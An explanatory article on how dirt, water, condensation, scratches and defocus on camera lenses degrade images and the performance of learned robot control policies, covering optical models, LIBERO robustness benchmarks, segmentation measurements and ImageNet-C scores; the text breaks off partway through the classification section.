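# Dirty, Blurred and Partly Covered Cameras in Learned Robot Control

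## How robot cameras become degraded and why learned policies are exposed

Many recent robots are controlled by a neural network that takes in camera images, often with a written instruction and the robot's joint angles, and outputs motor commands. Roboticists call this learned function a policy. Most of its information about where things are comes from the images, so anything that degrades an image can also degrade the robot's movement. Engineers call any such image degradation a corruption, whether it happens physically or is added by software for a test. Contamination is corruption caused by material on the camera's glass, such as dust, oil, mud, water droplets or condensation.

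Suppose a robot arm is instructed to "turn on the stove and put the moka pot on it", and coffee splashes onto the camera above its gripper, leaving a drop on the lens protector, the transparent window in front of the lens. The drop bends and scatters the light passing through it, so one patch of the picture becomes a brownish blur while the rest stays clear. The policy's image encoder turns the picture into a long list of numbers, and the numbers for that patch now represent the coffee instead of the scene behind it. The rest of the network combines the numbers with the instruction and the joint angles and outputs, say, ten small movements, which the motors carry out. If the blur hides the pot's handle, the gripper may end up slightly to one side of it. The camera then takes the next picture from that new position, with the same blur on it.

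The moka pot task belongs to LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated robot-arm tasks. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulates a very similar accident, with splashes of water, milk, coffee or juice over roughly 5%, 17% or 36% of the image.

### What a policy learns, and what it never meets

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a policy that begins as a vision-language model, a network pretrained to relate pictures and text, and is then trained further on robot data. Early VLAs output movements as discrete tokens, much as a chatbot outputs words. Many newer ones, including π0.5 and the smaller SmolVLA, refine random numbers into a smooth sequence of motions.

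That sequence is called an action chunk. The policy predicts it from one observation, and the robot executes it before the policy predicts again. An episode is one attempt at a task, from the starting state to success, failure or timeout. In LIBERO-MOR, a chunk covers ten simulation steps and an episode times out after 220, so the policy makes at most 22 predictions per episode.

Most of these policies learn by behaviour cloning, which trains them to reproduce the actions in recorded demonstrations. *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) defines the training objective as an average, over every moment of every demonstration, of a score for how much the policy's action differs from the human demonstrator's. Training adjusts the network to make this average as low as possible. The average covers only recorded images, so if the demonstrators worked with clean lenses, the objective does not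 determine what the network should output for an image of a kitchen with a brown blur across it. The network will still output an action, because a standard policy has no output that means "this picture is unusable".

Older machine-vision software often has an explicit check for unreliable estimates. *An Optical Model for Image Artifacts Produced by Dust Particles on Lenses* (Willson, Maimone and colleagues, 2005) describes the stereo software on NASA's Spirit and Opportunity rovers, which estimates distance by matching small windows between a left and a right image. When the software finds no clear best match, it discards the estimate, so the rover plans with fewer but more reliable distances. Hand-written software does not always have this protection, though. *Stereo Vision-Based Underground Muck Pile Detection for Autonomous LHD Bucket Loading*, a study of a mining loader, also relies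 on matching two images, but there a dust-blocked view would produce nonsensical results, and the loader's cameras had no cleaning mechanism. Behaviour cloning does not by itself supply the kind of explicit check that protects the rovers.

### Where the cameras sit

A wrist camera is mounted on the arm just behind the gripper and gives a close view of whatever the robot is about to touch. A head camera sits on top of a humanoid or two-armed robot and looks down over the workspace. Fixed cameras are mounted on a tripod, wall or table frame and do not move with the robot. LIBERO policies typically receive two images, an "agent view" from a fixed camera and a wrist view.

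A camera's position affects both how dirty it is likely to get and how much the dirt matters. A wrist camera works close to splashing, cutting and pouring, and it may also be the camera the robot relies on most. *Blackout vs. Freeze* (2026) tested π0.5 on a real WidowX arm that had to put a block in a bowl. The arm succeeded in all ten trials with normal images and in nine with the scene camera blacked out, but it failed every trial when the wrist camera's image was black or frozen. The test covered one task with ten trials per condition, and a black or frozen image is a more severe fault than a smudged lens.

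A policy can still depend on a corrupted camera view when its wrist view is clean. In *Adapting Vision-Language-Action Models to Unknown Visual Disruptions During Execution* (2026), SmolVLA ran LIBERO's ten long tasks with only the agent view corrupted. Its success rate ranged from 39% to 70% depending on the type of corruption, which shows that the policy was still using that view.

### Sorting the conditions

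People who work on car cameras usually sort dirt by how it looks. In *WoodScape*, a driving dataset with 5,000 images labelled for soiling, Yogamani, Hughes and colleagues (2019) use two classes: opaque (typically mud and dust) and transparent (typically water and ice). They add that water often produces opaque regions in practice, so the material alone does not reliably indicate whether the soiling is opaque or transparent.

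For robot control, it is useful to describe a camera's degradation by what it does to light, how much of the image it covers, and how long it lasts. It can block light, scatter it so that light from the wrong direction washes out contrast, or blur the image by spreading light over neighbouring pixels. Coverage determines whether any part of the image is still clear, and duration determines whether the next image will provide better information.

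| Condition | Effect on light | Coverage | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dust | Blocks some; scatters strong sunlight | Separate spots, or a veil when there are many grains | Until wind or cleaning removes it |
| Mud | Blocks | Part, occasionally all | Until cleaning |
| Oily smudge | Scatters and blurs | Part or most | Until cleaning |
| Water droplet | Bends light, which blurs and distorts the view | Part | Until it runs off or dries |
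| Condensation | Scatters | Usually all | Until the glass warms or dries |
| Scratch | Scatters, most visibly near bright lights | Part | Until someone replaces the glass |
| Defocus | Blurs | All, though by different amounts at different distances | A few frames while autofocus searches, or until someone refocuses |

The rows describe typical cases, and a real lens can have several at once. For example, a greasy lens collects dust, and a half-wiped droplet leaves a smear. How long the soiling lasts also depends partly on the equipment. *SoildNet* (2019), a paper on detecting dirty car cameras, describes vehicles that spray warm water on the lens when software detects soiling. Mud may last seconds on such a vehicle, but on a robot arm with no washer it stays until a person notices it.

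Most of the degradations in the table last longer than one episode, or attempt at a task. A robot that starts an episode with a smudged lens will normally finish it with the same smudge, so the corruption is persistent. Many software tests instead draw new noise for every frame, which is a different problem for a policy that acts repeatedly.

### A stain on the lens and an obstacle in the room

In scene occlusion, an object in the world blocks the camera's view of its target, as when a cereal box hides a mug. The usual remedy is active viewing, in which the robot moves its camera until the box no longer hides the mug. In lens occlusion, the obstruction is attached to the camera and moves with it, as a blob of mud does.

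Guarnizo Orjuela, Scappatura and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Models by Restoring Corrupted Visual Inputs*, argue that this remedy fails for a spot on the lens. They reason that the spot is fixed in the camera frame, so it blocks part of the view wherever the robot goes. This argument motivates their Corruption Restoration Transformer, a network that repairs images before the policy receives them.

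A stain always covers the same part of the image, but the part of the world it hides changes when the camera turns. If a camera has a 60-degree field of view, a stain one tenth of the image wide can hide a mug of the same apparent width. Turning the camera about seven degrees brings the whole mug into clear view. The stain then hides a piece of the counter instead, which may not matter.

Mars scientists have used this fact to measure dust. In *Dust aerosol, clouds, and the atmospheric optical depth record*, Lemmon, Wolff and colleagues (2014) used sets of pictures in which the rover photographed the Sun repeatedly and changed only where the Sun fell on the detector. Differences in the Sun's measured brightness show how the camera's response varies across the frame, including the effect of dust on the window.

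One robot moved a camera to make up for missing views, although its lens was clean. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) put OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra in control of a two-armed robot and removed every view except the right wrist camera's. In one trial, the right arm swept, tilted and rolled until a corkscrew came into view, then held its camera on the scene while the left hand grasped the corkscrew. This took extra time, and the same layout had failed when the model was allowed fewer calls. The model's instructions had also suggested using an idle wrist camera in this way.

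Still, the claim holds in several situations that matter. Turning the camera does nothing about condensation or defocus, which affect the whole picture. A fixed camera cannot turn. A wrist camera has a subtler problem, because the gripper's fingers are attached to the same arm and so appear at nearly the same place in every image. During a search the robot can shift a mug out from behind a stain. At the moment of grasping, the mug has to be between the fingers, and if the stain covers that spot, no movement of the arm will uncover it. (A second arm with its own camera could help, as with the corkscrew.)

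Training is another obstacle. A policy cloned from demonstrations with clean lenses has no examples of anyone moving the camera to see what a stain hides. Policies like π0.5 and SmolVLA, which Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues tested, will therefore probably not move the camera usefully for this purpose. This limit comes from what the policies have learned, and the geometry is such that a better policy could do it.

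Some contamination also moves across the lens, as droplets do when they run. On the Curiosity rover, sand got onto the sapphire windows of the mast cameras and kept moving across them, according to *The Mars Science Laboratory record of optical depth measurements via solar imaging* (2023). After operators identified the problem, they generally avoided pointing the cameras steeply upward, above about 70 to 75 degrees for the telephoto camera. Moving a camera can make the contamination better or worse.

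### How often working cameras get dirty

The best counts of how often a camera's view is obstructed come from keyhole surgery, where the surgeon relies entirely on a small camera inside the body. *Quantifying lens obstructions in minimally invasive surgery* (Łącki, Kalia and colleagues, 2025) gathered five observational studies covering 249 procedures. The average number of obstructions per procedure ranged from 3.5 to 15, or one every 10 to 36 minutes. Surgeons had a poor view for 19% to 52% of operating time, but spent only 1% to 8% of operating time cleaning the lens. They often carried on with a poor view, especially in a critical phase.

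In the two of the five studies that covered robot-assisted surgery, the view was poor 41% and 52% of the time. A human surgeon steers those robots, so the figures describe the camera's working conditions but don't show how a learned policy would cope with them.

The counts also include obstructions other than dirt on the lens. The one study that separated the causes attributed 53% of obstructions to smoke from cautery tools, 35% to condensation and 12% to blood. Smoke hangs in the air in front of the lens, so only the other 47% were contamination of the lens itself. A speck of one square millimetre covers 1.3% of the lens on a 10 mm endoscope but 5.3% on a 4.9 mm one. Small cameras are convenient on a robot's wrist for the same reason they are convenient in surgery, and small specks probably block a similarly large share of their view.

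Dirt builds up more slowly on Mars, but nobody can wipe it off. Willson and colleagues date three contamination events on the rovers' hazard cameras to roughly the first 470 Martian days. They occurred while Spirit was grinding a rock, while Opportunity drove around its discarded heat shield, and as Opportunity drove out of a sand dune. Stereo ranging showed no noticeable loss. The science cameras, mounted higher up, were affected more over time. Lemmon and colleagues found that uneven dust on Opportunity's cameras required brightness corrections of up to 2% across the frame before a large dust storm and up to 23% after it. They also found that, for parts of the mission, dust on the camera windows blocked more sunlight than the Martian atmosphere did. Wind sometimes cleaned the windows.

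In both settings, the work itself often caused the problem. Cautery makes smoke and grinding makes dust, just as cooking makes splashes. Contamination is therefore more likely while a robot is working and needs its camera than while it stands idle. None of these figures comes from an arm running a learned policy, and endoscopes and rovers operate in extreme environments, so the figures can't be used to estimate how often cameras become contaminated in a warehouse or a home.

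### LIBERO and the success rate

Much of the evidence on corrupted images and robot arms comes from simulation, and a large share of that from LIBERO, a set of 130 simulated tasks. Liu and colleagues built it to study how robots keep learning new tasks without forgetting old ones, and the original design did not include camera faults. Each task has a written instruction and 50 demonstrations that human experts recorded by steering the simulated arm.

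Each of three ten-task suites varies one thing. LIBERO-Spatial changes a bowl's location, LIBERO-Object changes which item the robot must pick up, and LIBERO-Goal keeps the same objects but changes what the robot must do with them. The remaining hundred tasks mix these variations. Ten of them, which require longer sequences of steps, form LIBERO-Long, also known as LIBERO-10. Robustness studies such as LIBERO-MOR commonly use these four suites, which total 40 tasks.

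The simulator counts an episode as a success if the scene meets set conditions before time runs out. For "open the top drawer of the cabinet and put the bowl in it", the drawer must be open and the bowl must be inside. The success rate is the percentage of episodes that succeed. It doesn't measure how close a failed episode came or how clumsily the robot moved. Studies also use different time limits, such as 600 steps in the original evaluation and 220 in LIBERO-MOR, so a policy slowed by a blurred image might succeed under the first limit but fail under the second.

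The seven VLAs that Chen and colleagues tested complete between 79% and 97% of episodes on clean images. Because these starting points differ, it helps to also report retention, which is the success rate under corruption divided by the success rate on clean images. A policy that falls from 90% to 45% and one that falls from 60% to 30% both have a retention of 50%, though the first still completes 1.5 times as many episodes. Each VLA ran 200 clean episodes, five per task, so one changed outcome moves its clean success rate by half a percentage point.

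## How dust, water, scratches and defocus change the image

The fraction of its clean-camera success rate that a policy retains depends first on how the contamination changes the image. Dirt on a camera rarely looks like dirt in the image. A grain of dust on the lens protector usually appears as a faint grey disc many times wider than the grain, and a scratch may be invisible until a lamp comes into view. Both effects occur because a camera gathers light through an aperture, an opening with some width.

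### The thin-layer model

When a camera is focused on a mug, light from one point on the handle spreads out, passes through the lens protector and fills the aperture, and the lens focuses it onto one pixel. At the protector, this bundle of rays is nearly as wide as the aperture, so a grain of dust there blocks only some of the rays, and the pixel still receives the rest.

Gu, Ramamoorthi and colleagues (2009), in *Removing Image Artifacts Due to Dirty Camera Lenses and Thin Occluders*, expressed this as an equation for a thin layer between a camera and a scene in focus:

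I = I₀ · (α ∗ k) + I_α ∗ k

- I is the image the camera records.
- I₀ is the image it would record through clean glass.
- α is the fraction of light that the layer lets through at each point, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).
- I_α is the light that the layer itself sends into the camera, mostly by scattering light that arrives from elsewhere.
- k is the blur kernel of the layer, a set of weights that add up to one. For a round aperture it is a uniform disc.
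- ∗ is convolution, which here means replacing the value at each point with a weighted average of the values around it.

The first term comes from adding up the rays in the bundle. They all left the same point on the mug, so they have the same brightness, I₀, when they reach the glass. The layer multiplies each ray by the value of α where it crosses. I₀ can therefore come outside the sum, which leaves I₀ times the average of α over the disc that the bundle covers. That average is α ∗ k. Neighbouring pixels have overlapping discs, so the dirt looks blurred while the mug stays sharp.

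The scattered light needs one more step. The amount that a speck scatters toward a pixel is a sum over every direction from which light arrives, weighted by how strongly the speck redirects light from that direction. Gu and colleagues assume that lens dirt is thin enough for this weight to depend only on its optical thickness, τ. The weight then comes outside the sum, and what remains is c, the total light falling on the lens. Optical thickness also determines transmission (α ≈ e^−τ), so the scattered light can be written as I_α = c · f(α), where the function f depends on the material. Writing a for α ∗ k and b for f(α) ∗ k gives a shorter form:

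I = I₀ · a + c · b

The maps a and b describe the dirty camera and change only when the dirt changes, while c changes with the lighting.

To test this simplification, Gu and colleagues projected a shifting checkerboard onto a scene and photographed it through a dirty lens. When a point in the scene lay in a black square, its pixel received only light scattered by the dirt, and when the point lay in a white square, the pixel also received light from the scene that passed through the dirt. The darkest value at each pixel therefore measures the scattered light, and the difference between the brightest and darkest values measures the transmitted light. A checkerboard lights only half the scene, so the brightest and darkest values should add up to the value under full white light, and they did with an average error of 0.6%.

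Multiplying by a darkens the image but keeps its edges. If a = 0.5, an edge between brightness levels 200 and 100 becomes an edge between 100 and 50, in the same place and just as sharp. Detail disappears only when a gets close to zero. At a = 0.02, a scene that would have spanned 255 brightness levels spans about five. The scattered light, c · b, reduces contrast by adding brightness that carries no detail.

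The total c includes light from outside the picture, because a lens receives light from a much wider range of directions than the sensor records. Gu and colleagues took two photographs through the same house dust and fingerprints, and the estimated scattered light was four to five times as strong in one as in the other. A ceiling lamp just out of frame could wash out a robot's image, and the effect could grow as the arm turned the camera toward the lamp.

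Sha, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Characterization and Correction of the Scattering Background Produced by Dust*, measured scattered light in a telescope that photographs the faint gas around the Sun, which is an extreme case. They let dust settle on the lens for the equivalent of four to seven days, then cleaned it in stages, taking an image after each stage. The scattered background rose with the amount of dust, and dust near the centre of the lens contributed more than dust near the edge. The background's brightness also varied with direction around the Sun, which a single total c cannot describe. The thin-layer model works best when no single light source dominates.

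### A speck of dust and a spot of mud

*Model of Image Artifacts From Dust Particles* (NASA Tech Briefs, 2008) describes a model by Reg Willson of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in which the share of a pixel's light that a dust speck removes equals the share of the cross-section of the pixel's bundle of rays that the speck covers. If a camera has a 2 mm aperture and a lens protector 30 mm in front of it, and is focused on a distant scene, each pixel's bundle is 2 mm wide at the protector. A speck 0.3 mm across on the protector would then remove (0.3 / 2)², or about 2%, of the pixel's light.

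The speck affects every pixel whose bundle touches it. A bundle touches the speck when their centres are less than 1.15 mm apart, which is half the bundle's width plus half the speck's. The grey disc is therefore 2.3 mm wide at the protector, or about 4.4 degrees across from 30 mm away.

Suppose this camera has a 70-degree view and its image is 224 pixels wide, a common input size for robot policies. With an ordinary lens that keeps straight lines straight, each degree near the centre covers about 2.8 pixels. The speck produces a disc about 12 pixels wide and at most 2% darker than its surroundings. On a white wall with a brightness of 200 out of 255, the disc is four or five levels darker than the wall around it.

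A single grain is therefore harmless in most lighting, but many grains together veil the whole image. If 0.3 mm grains cover a fifth of the glass, each 2 mm bundle of light crosses about nine of them, so every pixel loses roughly 20% of its light and the image darkens fairly evenly. The light that the grains scatter is likely to matter more than the darkening, especially in sunlight.

A smaller aperture makes the disc smaller and darker. With a 1 mm aperture, the same speck would cover 9% of the bundle. To test the model, Willson photographed a white target through a dusty lens at f/11, f/16 and f/22, and the artifacts resembled those the model produced.

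If an opaque spot of mud 3 mm across replaces the speck, it is wider than the bundle and can block some bundles completely. It does so when the centres of the bundle and the spot are within 0.5 mm of each other, which gives a black core 1 mm wide at the protector. From 30 mm away, the core spans about 1.9 degrees, or 5 pixels. Around it is a rim where the mud blocks only part of each bundle. Including the core, the dimmed area is 5 mm wide at the protector, which is about 9.5 degrees, or 27 pixels.

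For a mug 30 cm from the camera, the core hides a patch of the mug about 1 cm wide and the rim dims an area about 5 cm wide. If the mug's handle falls in the rim, it still appears in the image, but dimmer. Processing that one image cannot recover a handle that falls in the core, though software can fill the gap with a guess.

*Seeing through Unclear Glass* (Li and Cao, 2025) describes the same structure in real photographs taken through dirty glass 3 to 12 cm from the lens. In these photographs, thick contaminants such as muddy water leave a completely blocked centre surrounded by a partly blocked ring, while thin dirt causes only partial blocking. The worked example shows that width matters as well as thickness, because even an opaque speck cannot fully block a pixel if it is narrower than the bundle of rays reaching that pixel.

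### Droplets, condensation and scratches

A water droplet acts as a small lens, so it doesn't fit the thin-layer model, in which light either passes straight through the glass or joins a smooth haze. *Waterdrop Stereo* (2016) models the shapes of drops and the paths of light through them, and treats each drop as a fisheye lens that warps the scene. In the optical model of *Raindrop Clarity* (2024), a collection of photographs taken through wet glass 5 to 25 cm from the camera, the scene appears upside down in each drop.

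A water droplet gathers light from a wide range of directions. *Rain rendering for evaluating and improving robustness to bad weather* (2020) puts the field of view of a falling raindrop at about 165 degrees, compared with 70 to 100 for common cameras. A droplet on glass is flatter, so its field of view is probably narrower, but it can still bring in light from outside the frame.

When the camera is focused on the scene, the small upside-down picture in the droplet blurs into a smooth patch. The patch's size follows the same geometry as the mud spot's, so a 3 mm droplet on the protector in the example would affect an area about 27 pixels wide, with a 5-pixel core in which none of the light follows its normal path. Unlike mud, the droplet does not always darken the image. If it bends light from a window into the camera, it can produce a bright patch where the camera is pointed at a dark counter.

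Condensation is a film of very small droplets, each of which deflects light slightly. A pixel therefore receives light from a small area of the scene instead of a single point, and the scene itself becomes blurred. The thin-layer equation has no term for this, because k blurs only the layer. Adding one gives:

I = (I₀ ∗ h) · a + c · b

Here h is a second blur kernel, which describes how far the film spreads the light from each point in the scene. *Learning Latent Transmission and Glare Maps for Lens Veiling Glare Removal* (Qian, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses an equation of this form for cheap lenses that both blur the picture and scatter light.

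Multiplication leaves an edge where it was, but convolution turns it into a gradual ramp. A film that deflects light by up to two degrees in any direction spreads each point over about 11 pixels of the 224-pixel image. A thin object such as a cable can fade into its background even though the image is still bright.

Much lens dirt scatters light mainly forward, so some of the scattered light still carries the pattern of the scene behind it. Gu and colleagues noticed this when they filmed in a park through a lens with fingerprints, dust and dried raindrops on it. To account for it, they added a term, w · I₀, that adds back a sharp copy of the scene. They set w by trial and error, and values between 0.2 and 0.8 worked well. But as they acknowledge, real forward scattering often smooths the incoming light, and with condensation that smoothing is most of the damage to the image.

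Scratches produce flare, which is light that spreads across the image from a bright source. *How to Train Neural Networks for Flare Removal* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2020) explains that every real lens scatters a small fraction of the light passing through it. This scattered light is normally too faint to notice, but it becomes visible when a source such as the Sun is many orders of magnitude brighter than everything else. Dust then adds a rainbow-like effect, and scratches add streaks that seem to radiate from the source.

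Wu and colleagues calculate the pattern by treating light as a wave. They describe the lens with a pupil function:

P(u, v) = A(u, v) · exp(iφ(u, v))

The pupil function P(u, v) = A(u, v)e^{iφ(u, v)} describes how a lens changes light passing through the point (u, v) of its aperture. A is the fraction of the wave's amplitude that passes through, and φ is the phase shift. The image of a single point of light, called the point spread function, is the squared magnitude of the Fourier transform of P. A clean round aperture concentrates the light in a small spot. A scratch adds a thin line to A, and the Fourier transform of a thin line spreads at right angles to it, so the light forms a streak perpendicular to the scratch. *ISETHDR* (2024) applies the same calculation to simulated driving scenes, with adjustable amounts of dust and numbers of scratches.

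*Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) studied scratches as a possible form of sabotage and tested them on acrylic and glass covers. The scratches had little visible effect until light from a compact bright source, such as a headlight or a strong reflection, passed through the damaged area. A scratched camera can therefore look fine for most of a day. On the protector in the worked example, the light that reaches the aperture from a distant lamp crosses a disc 2 mm wide, so the lamp has to be within about two degrees of the direction of a small scratch to produce a streak. On a wrist camera, the streak could appear and disappear during an episode as the camera moves.

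Gu and colleagues list lens flare as a failure case for their model. The model assumes that the scattering map b stays fixed and only the illumination term c changes, but a flare streak moves when the lamp moves relative to the camera, so b changes too.

Heavier scratching degrades the image even without a bright light. Wang, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Removing Image Artifacts From Scratched Lens Protectors*, photographed 1,251 scenes through both a normal protector and a randomly scratched one. Intense lights produced flare, and weaker light produced a haze-like mixture of blur, scattering and dimming. On the 281 pairs they kept for evaluation, the scratched images had an average peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of 17.94 decibels. PSNR is a logarithmic measure of the average difference between two images, and higher values mean a closer match. This average corresponds to a typical error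 of about 13% of the full brightness range.

### Defocus

Defocus can blur an image even when the lens is clean. A lens brings light from only one distance to a sharp point on the sensor, and light from a nearer or farther point spreads into a small disc called the blur circle. Early computer graphics ignored this by assuming a pinhole camera. *A Lens and Aperture Camera Model for Synthetic Image Generation* (Potmesil and Chakravarty, 1981) added a lens and an aperture so that synthetic pictures could go out of focus like real ones.

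The size of the blur circle follows from the thin-lens equation. Let f be the focal length, D the diameter of the aperture, s the distance at which the camera is focused, and d the distance to the object. The lens focuses light from the object at a distance fd / (d − f) behind it, but the sensor sits at fs / (s − f). Between the lens and the object's point of focus, the light forms a cone that starts with width D and narrows to nothing. Similar triangles give the width of that cone where it meets the sensor (or, if the sensor comes first, the width it still has there):

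B = D · f · |d − s| / (d · (s − f))

A 4 mm lens at f/2 has an aperture half its focal length, or 2 mm wide. Suppose the lens is focused at 0.5 m and the object is a mug 0.1 m away, as it might be when the gripper is about to close on it. Each point on the mug then spreads into a blur circle with diameter B = 2 × 4 × 400 / (100 × 496), or about 0.065 mm. If each pixel on the sensor is 3 micrometres wide, the circle is about 21 pixels across.

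The blur is less severe in the image the policy receives, which has a lower resolution. Reducing the image width from 1920 to 224 pixels shrinks everything by a factor of 8.6, so the blur circle becomes 2.5 pixels wide. The table applies the formula to the same camera at other distances.

| Camera focused at | Object at | Blur circle on sensor | In 1920-pixel image | In 224-pixel image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
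| 0.5 m | 1 m | 0.008 mm | 2.7 pixels | 0.3 pixels |
| 0.5 m | 0.1 m | 0.065 mm | 21 pixels | 2.5 pixels |
| 0.1 m | 0.5 m | 0.067 mm | 22 pixels | 2.6 pixels |
| 0.03 m | 0.5 m | 0.29 mm | 96 pixels | 11 pixels |

The reduction removes almost all of the blur in the first row but leaves some in the second. A blur of 2.5 pixels corresponds to 1.6 mm on the mug, so a 5 mm gap between a finger and the handle should still be visible, but a 1 mm gap would mostly disappear.

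The last row shows that if autofocus locks onto dirt on a protector 30 mm away, the dirt becomes sharp and the entire workspace blurs, assuming the lens can focus that close. *Raindrop Clarity* contains real examples of this change in focus, because its photographers focused on the drops for some pictures and on the background for others.

Downscaling the image helps only with fine blur. The mud spot in the earlier example covers 12% of the image's width at any resolution, and downscaling does not restore lost contrast.

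### Measurements through contaminated glass

These calculations use idealised discs and an imaginary lens. The Contaminated Lens Protectors dataset (*CLP*; Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) provides measurements with real dirt at controlled distances. Park and colleagues built a 3D-printed holder that fixes a glass plate 0, 1, 3 or 5 cm in front of a smartphone camera. They used a phone because collecting the pictures with robots or vehicles would have been expensive.

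The dataset covers 300 scenes, indoors and outdoors, by day and by night, with the camera pointing up, down or level. Each scene has one photograph without a plate and, at each of the four gaps, one through clean glass and one through contaminated glass. That makes nine images per scene and 2,700 in total, although the paper's introduction gives 4,800 degraded images. Each scene uses a single contaminant. The team splashed a dense mixture of wet soil onto the plate for mud, sprayed water for droplets and used hot steam for condensation.

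Park and colleagues then tested semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns every pixel to a class such as "table" or "cup". Four annotators outlined objects from 114 classes in the photographs taken without a plate. The camera and scene had not moved, so the same outlines applied to the contaminated versions. The score is mean intersection over union. For each class, the area where the prediction and annotation overlap is divided by the total area covered by either, and the results are averaged over classes. A perfect score is 100.

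One of the networks, Mask2Former, learned from 240 of the scenes, including their contaminated images. Its scores on the other 60 were:

| Glass | 0 cm | 1 cm | 3 cm | 5 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41.1 | 40.2 | 40.6 | 40.3 |
| Water droplets | 39.5 | 39.4 | 37.4 | 37.4 |
| Mud | 27.4 | 23.8 | 19.3 | 17.3 |
| Condensation | 30.3 | 33.6 | 33.5 | 32.5 |

Comparisons along a row are more reliable than comparisons between contaminants, because each row uses the same scenes with the plate at different positions, while mud, droplets and condensation appear in different scenes. The glass itself has almost no effect, since Mask2Former averages 40.6 through clean glass and 41.1 with no glass, according to the supplement to *CLP*.

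The thin-layer model suggests why mud becomes much more harmful as the gap between the glass and the lens grows. At 0 cm, the light for every pixel passes through the same few millimetres of glass, so all the pixels lose about the same share of light. Li and Cao describe glass this close to the lens as making the aperture smaller, which dims the picture but preserves much of its fine detail. At 5 cm, the light for each pixel passes through a different part of the glass, so any patch of mud wider than the aperture creates an area with no light from the scene.

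The camera also takes in more of the plate. With the 2 mm aperture and 70-degree view from the worked example, the light for the whole picture passes through a strip 2 mm wide at zero gap, 16 mm wide at 1 cm and 72 mm wide at 5 cm. If mud is spread evenly over the plate, the average loss of light is the same at every gap. What changes is whether all the pixels lose some of their light or some pixels lose all of it, and the second is worse for recognising objects. (A thick patch directly over the aperture would black out the whole image at zero gap, so a small gap is only safer on average.)

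Mask2Former's score fell even though it had trained on muddy images, so unfamiliarity alone cannot explain the drop. SoMA, which trained only on images without a plate, fell from 36.1 to 22.5 as the gap grew, and a network using DINOv2, a large pretrained image encoder, fell from 40.2 to 24.2. Because these networks differ considerably in design and training, the cause is more likely to be the loss of information in the image than a weakness in any one network.

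Condensation behaves differently because it covers the plate more or less evenly. When the plate moves farther from the camera, every pixel still has about the same loss of light and the same scattering. The blur also barely changes. If the film deflects a ray by a small angle, the ray's origin in the scene shifts by that angle times the distance between the film and the scene. For an object 50 cm from the camera, moving the plate from 0 to 5 cm reduces that distance, and so the blur, by 10%. This is consistent with the scores, which stay between about 30 and 34 and are lowest at 0 cm. Evaporation could also explain the pattern if the team photographed the plate at 0 cm first.

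A check in the supplement shows how condensation removes detail. To confirm that the camera had not moved, Park and colleagues matched distinctive points between the contaminated photographs and those taken without a plate. Over 94% of image pairs with water and over 88% with mud lined up to within one pixel. With condensation, only about 65% did at 0 and 1 cm, and more than 80% at 3 and 5 cm. Park and colleagues attribute the misses to blur that made the points hard to find. Mud and droplets left enough clear background for matching.

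The supplement also breaks the scores down by object. Under mud, scores were much lower for pens and cables, which are thin and take up few pixels, than for keyboards and fire extinguishers. Three of the four networks in that comparison scored below 2 on pens, while SoMA reached 41.8. All four scored between 8 and 28 on cables, and between 54 and 91 on keyboards and fire extinguishers.

Park and colleagues conclude that the position and coverage of contamination often matter more than the gap between the lens and the protector. Their segmentation results support this for droplets and condensation, where Mask2Former's score changes by only two or three points across the gaps. The conclusion as stated is harder to accept for mud. Muddy images score 13.7 points below clean ones at zero gap, and increasing the gap to 5 cm lowers the score by another 10.1 points.

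Part of the disagreement comes from basing the remark on PSNR, which averages brightness errors and so understates the difference between dim pixels and black ones. Suppose one image loses half its light everywhere and another loses all its light in half its pixels. By PSNR, the second is only about 3 decibels worse, but it may be missing half the objects, while the first still contains all of them.

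Coverage and distance are not separate causes. The supplement shows patches of mud changing position and size in the image as the plate moves, so distance acts largely by changing what the mud covers. Coverage also matters when distance is not a factor. *Performance Degradation of Object Detection Neural Networks Under Natural Visual Contamination* simulated six traffic scenes with ten levels of mud on each. The mud reduced the performance of every object detector tested, and the smaller versions of the networks were more sensitive to it.

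## What image-classification research found and how far it carries over

An established method in computer vision is to add simulated mud to pictures and measure how much worse a network performs. Its best-known form is ImageNet-C, a 2019 test for image classifiers, which take one picture and output one label, such as "toucan". Classifiers are easy to test because a researcher needs only labelled pictures and software to degrade them, whereas a robot policy has to run through a whole episode to give one result. Classification research therefore has much larger samples, but only some of its findings apply to a robot arm.

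### ImageNet-C and its scores

ImageNet is a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 types of corruption to photographs held out from training.

| Family | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot and impulse noise |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
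| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Each corruption has five severity levels, which makes 75 degraded versions of every photograph. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train networks on these corruptions, because they want to measure how well a network handles degradation that was not in its training data.

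Their main score is the corruption error, or CE. Let E(s, c) be the percentage of images that a network mislabels at severity s of corruption c. Then:

CE(c) = Σ E(s, c) / Σ E_AlexNet(s, c)

Both sums run over the five severities. AlexNet, a classifier from 2012, is the baseline, and dividing by its errors puts easy and hard corruptions on a similar scale. The mean corruption error is the average of the 15 CE values.

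A network that mislabels fewer clean images will usually mislabel fewer corrupted ones too, so a low CE doesn't show that it resists corruption especially well. Relative CE counts only the errors that the corruption adds:

Relative CE(c) = Σ [E(s, c) − E(clean)] / Σ [E_AlexNet(s, c) − E_AlexNet(clean)]

For example, AlexNet mislabels 43.5% of clean images and, averaged over the five severities, 82.0% of images with defocus blur. ResNet-50, a later network, mislabels 23.9% of clean images. Its CE for defocus blur is 75%, which implies a mean error of 0.75 × 82.0, or 61.5%. The last column below gives retention, here the share of its clean accuracy that each network keeps.

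| Network | Clean error | Error under defocus | Increase | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 82.0% | 38.5 points | 32% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 61.5% | 37.6 points | 51% |

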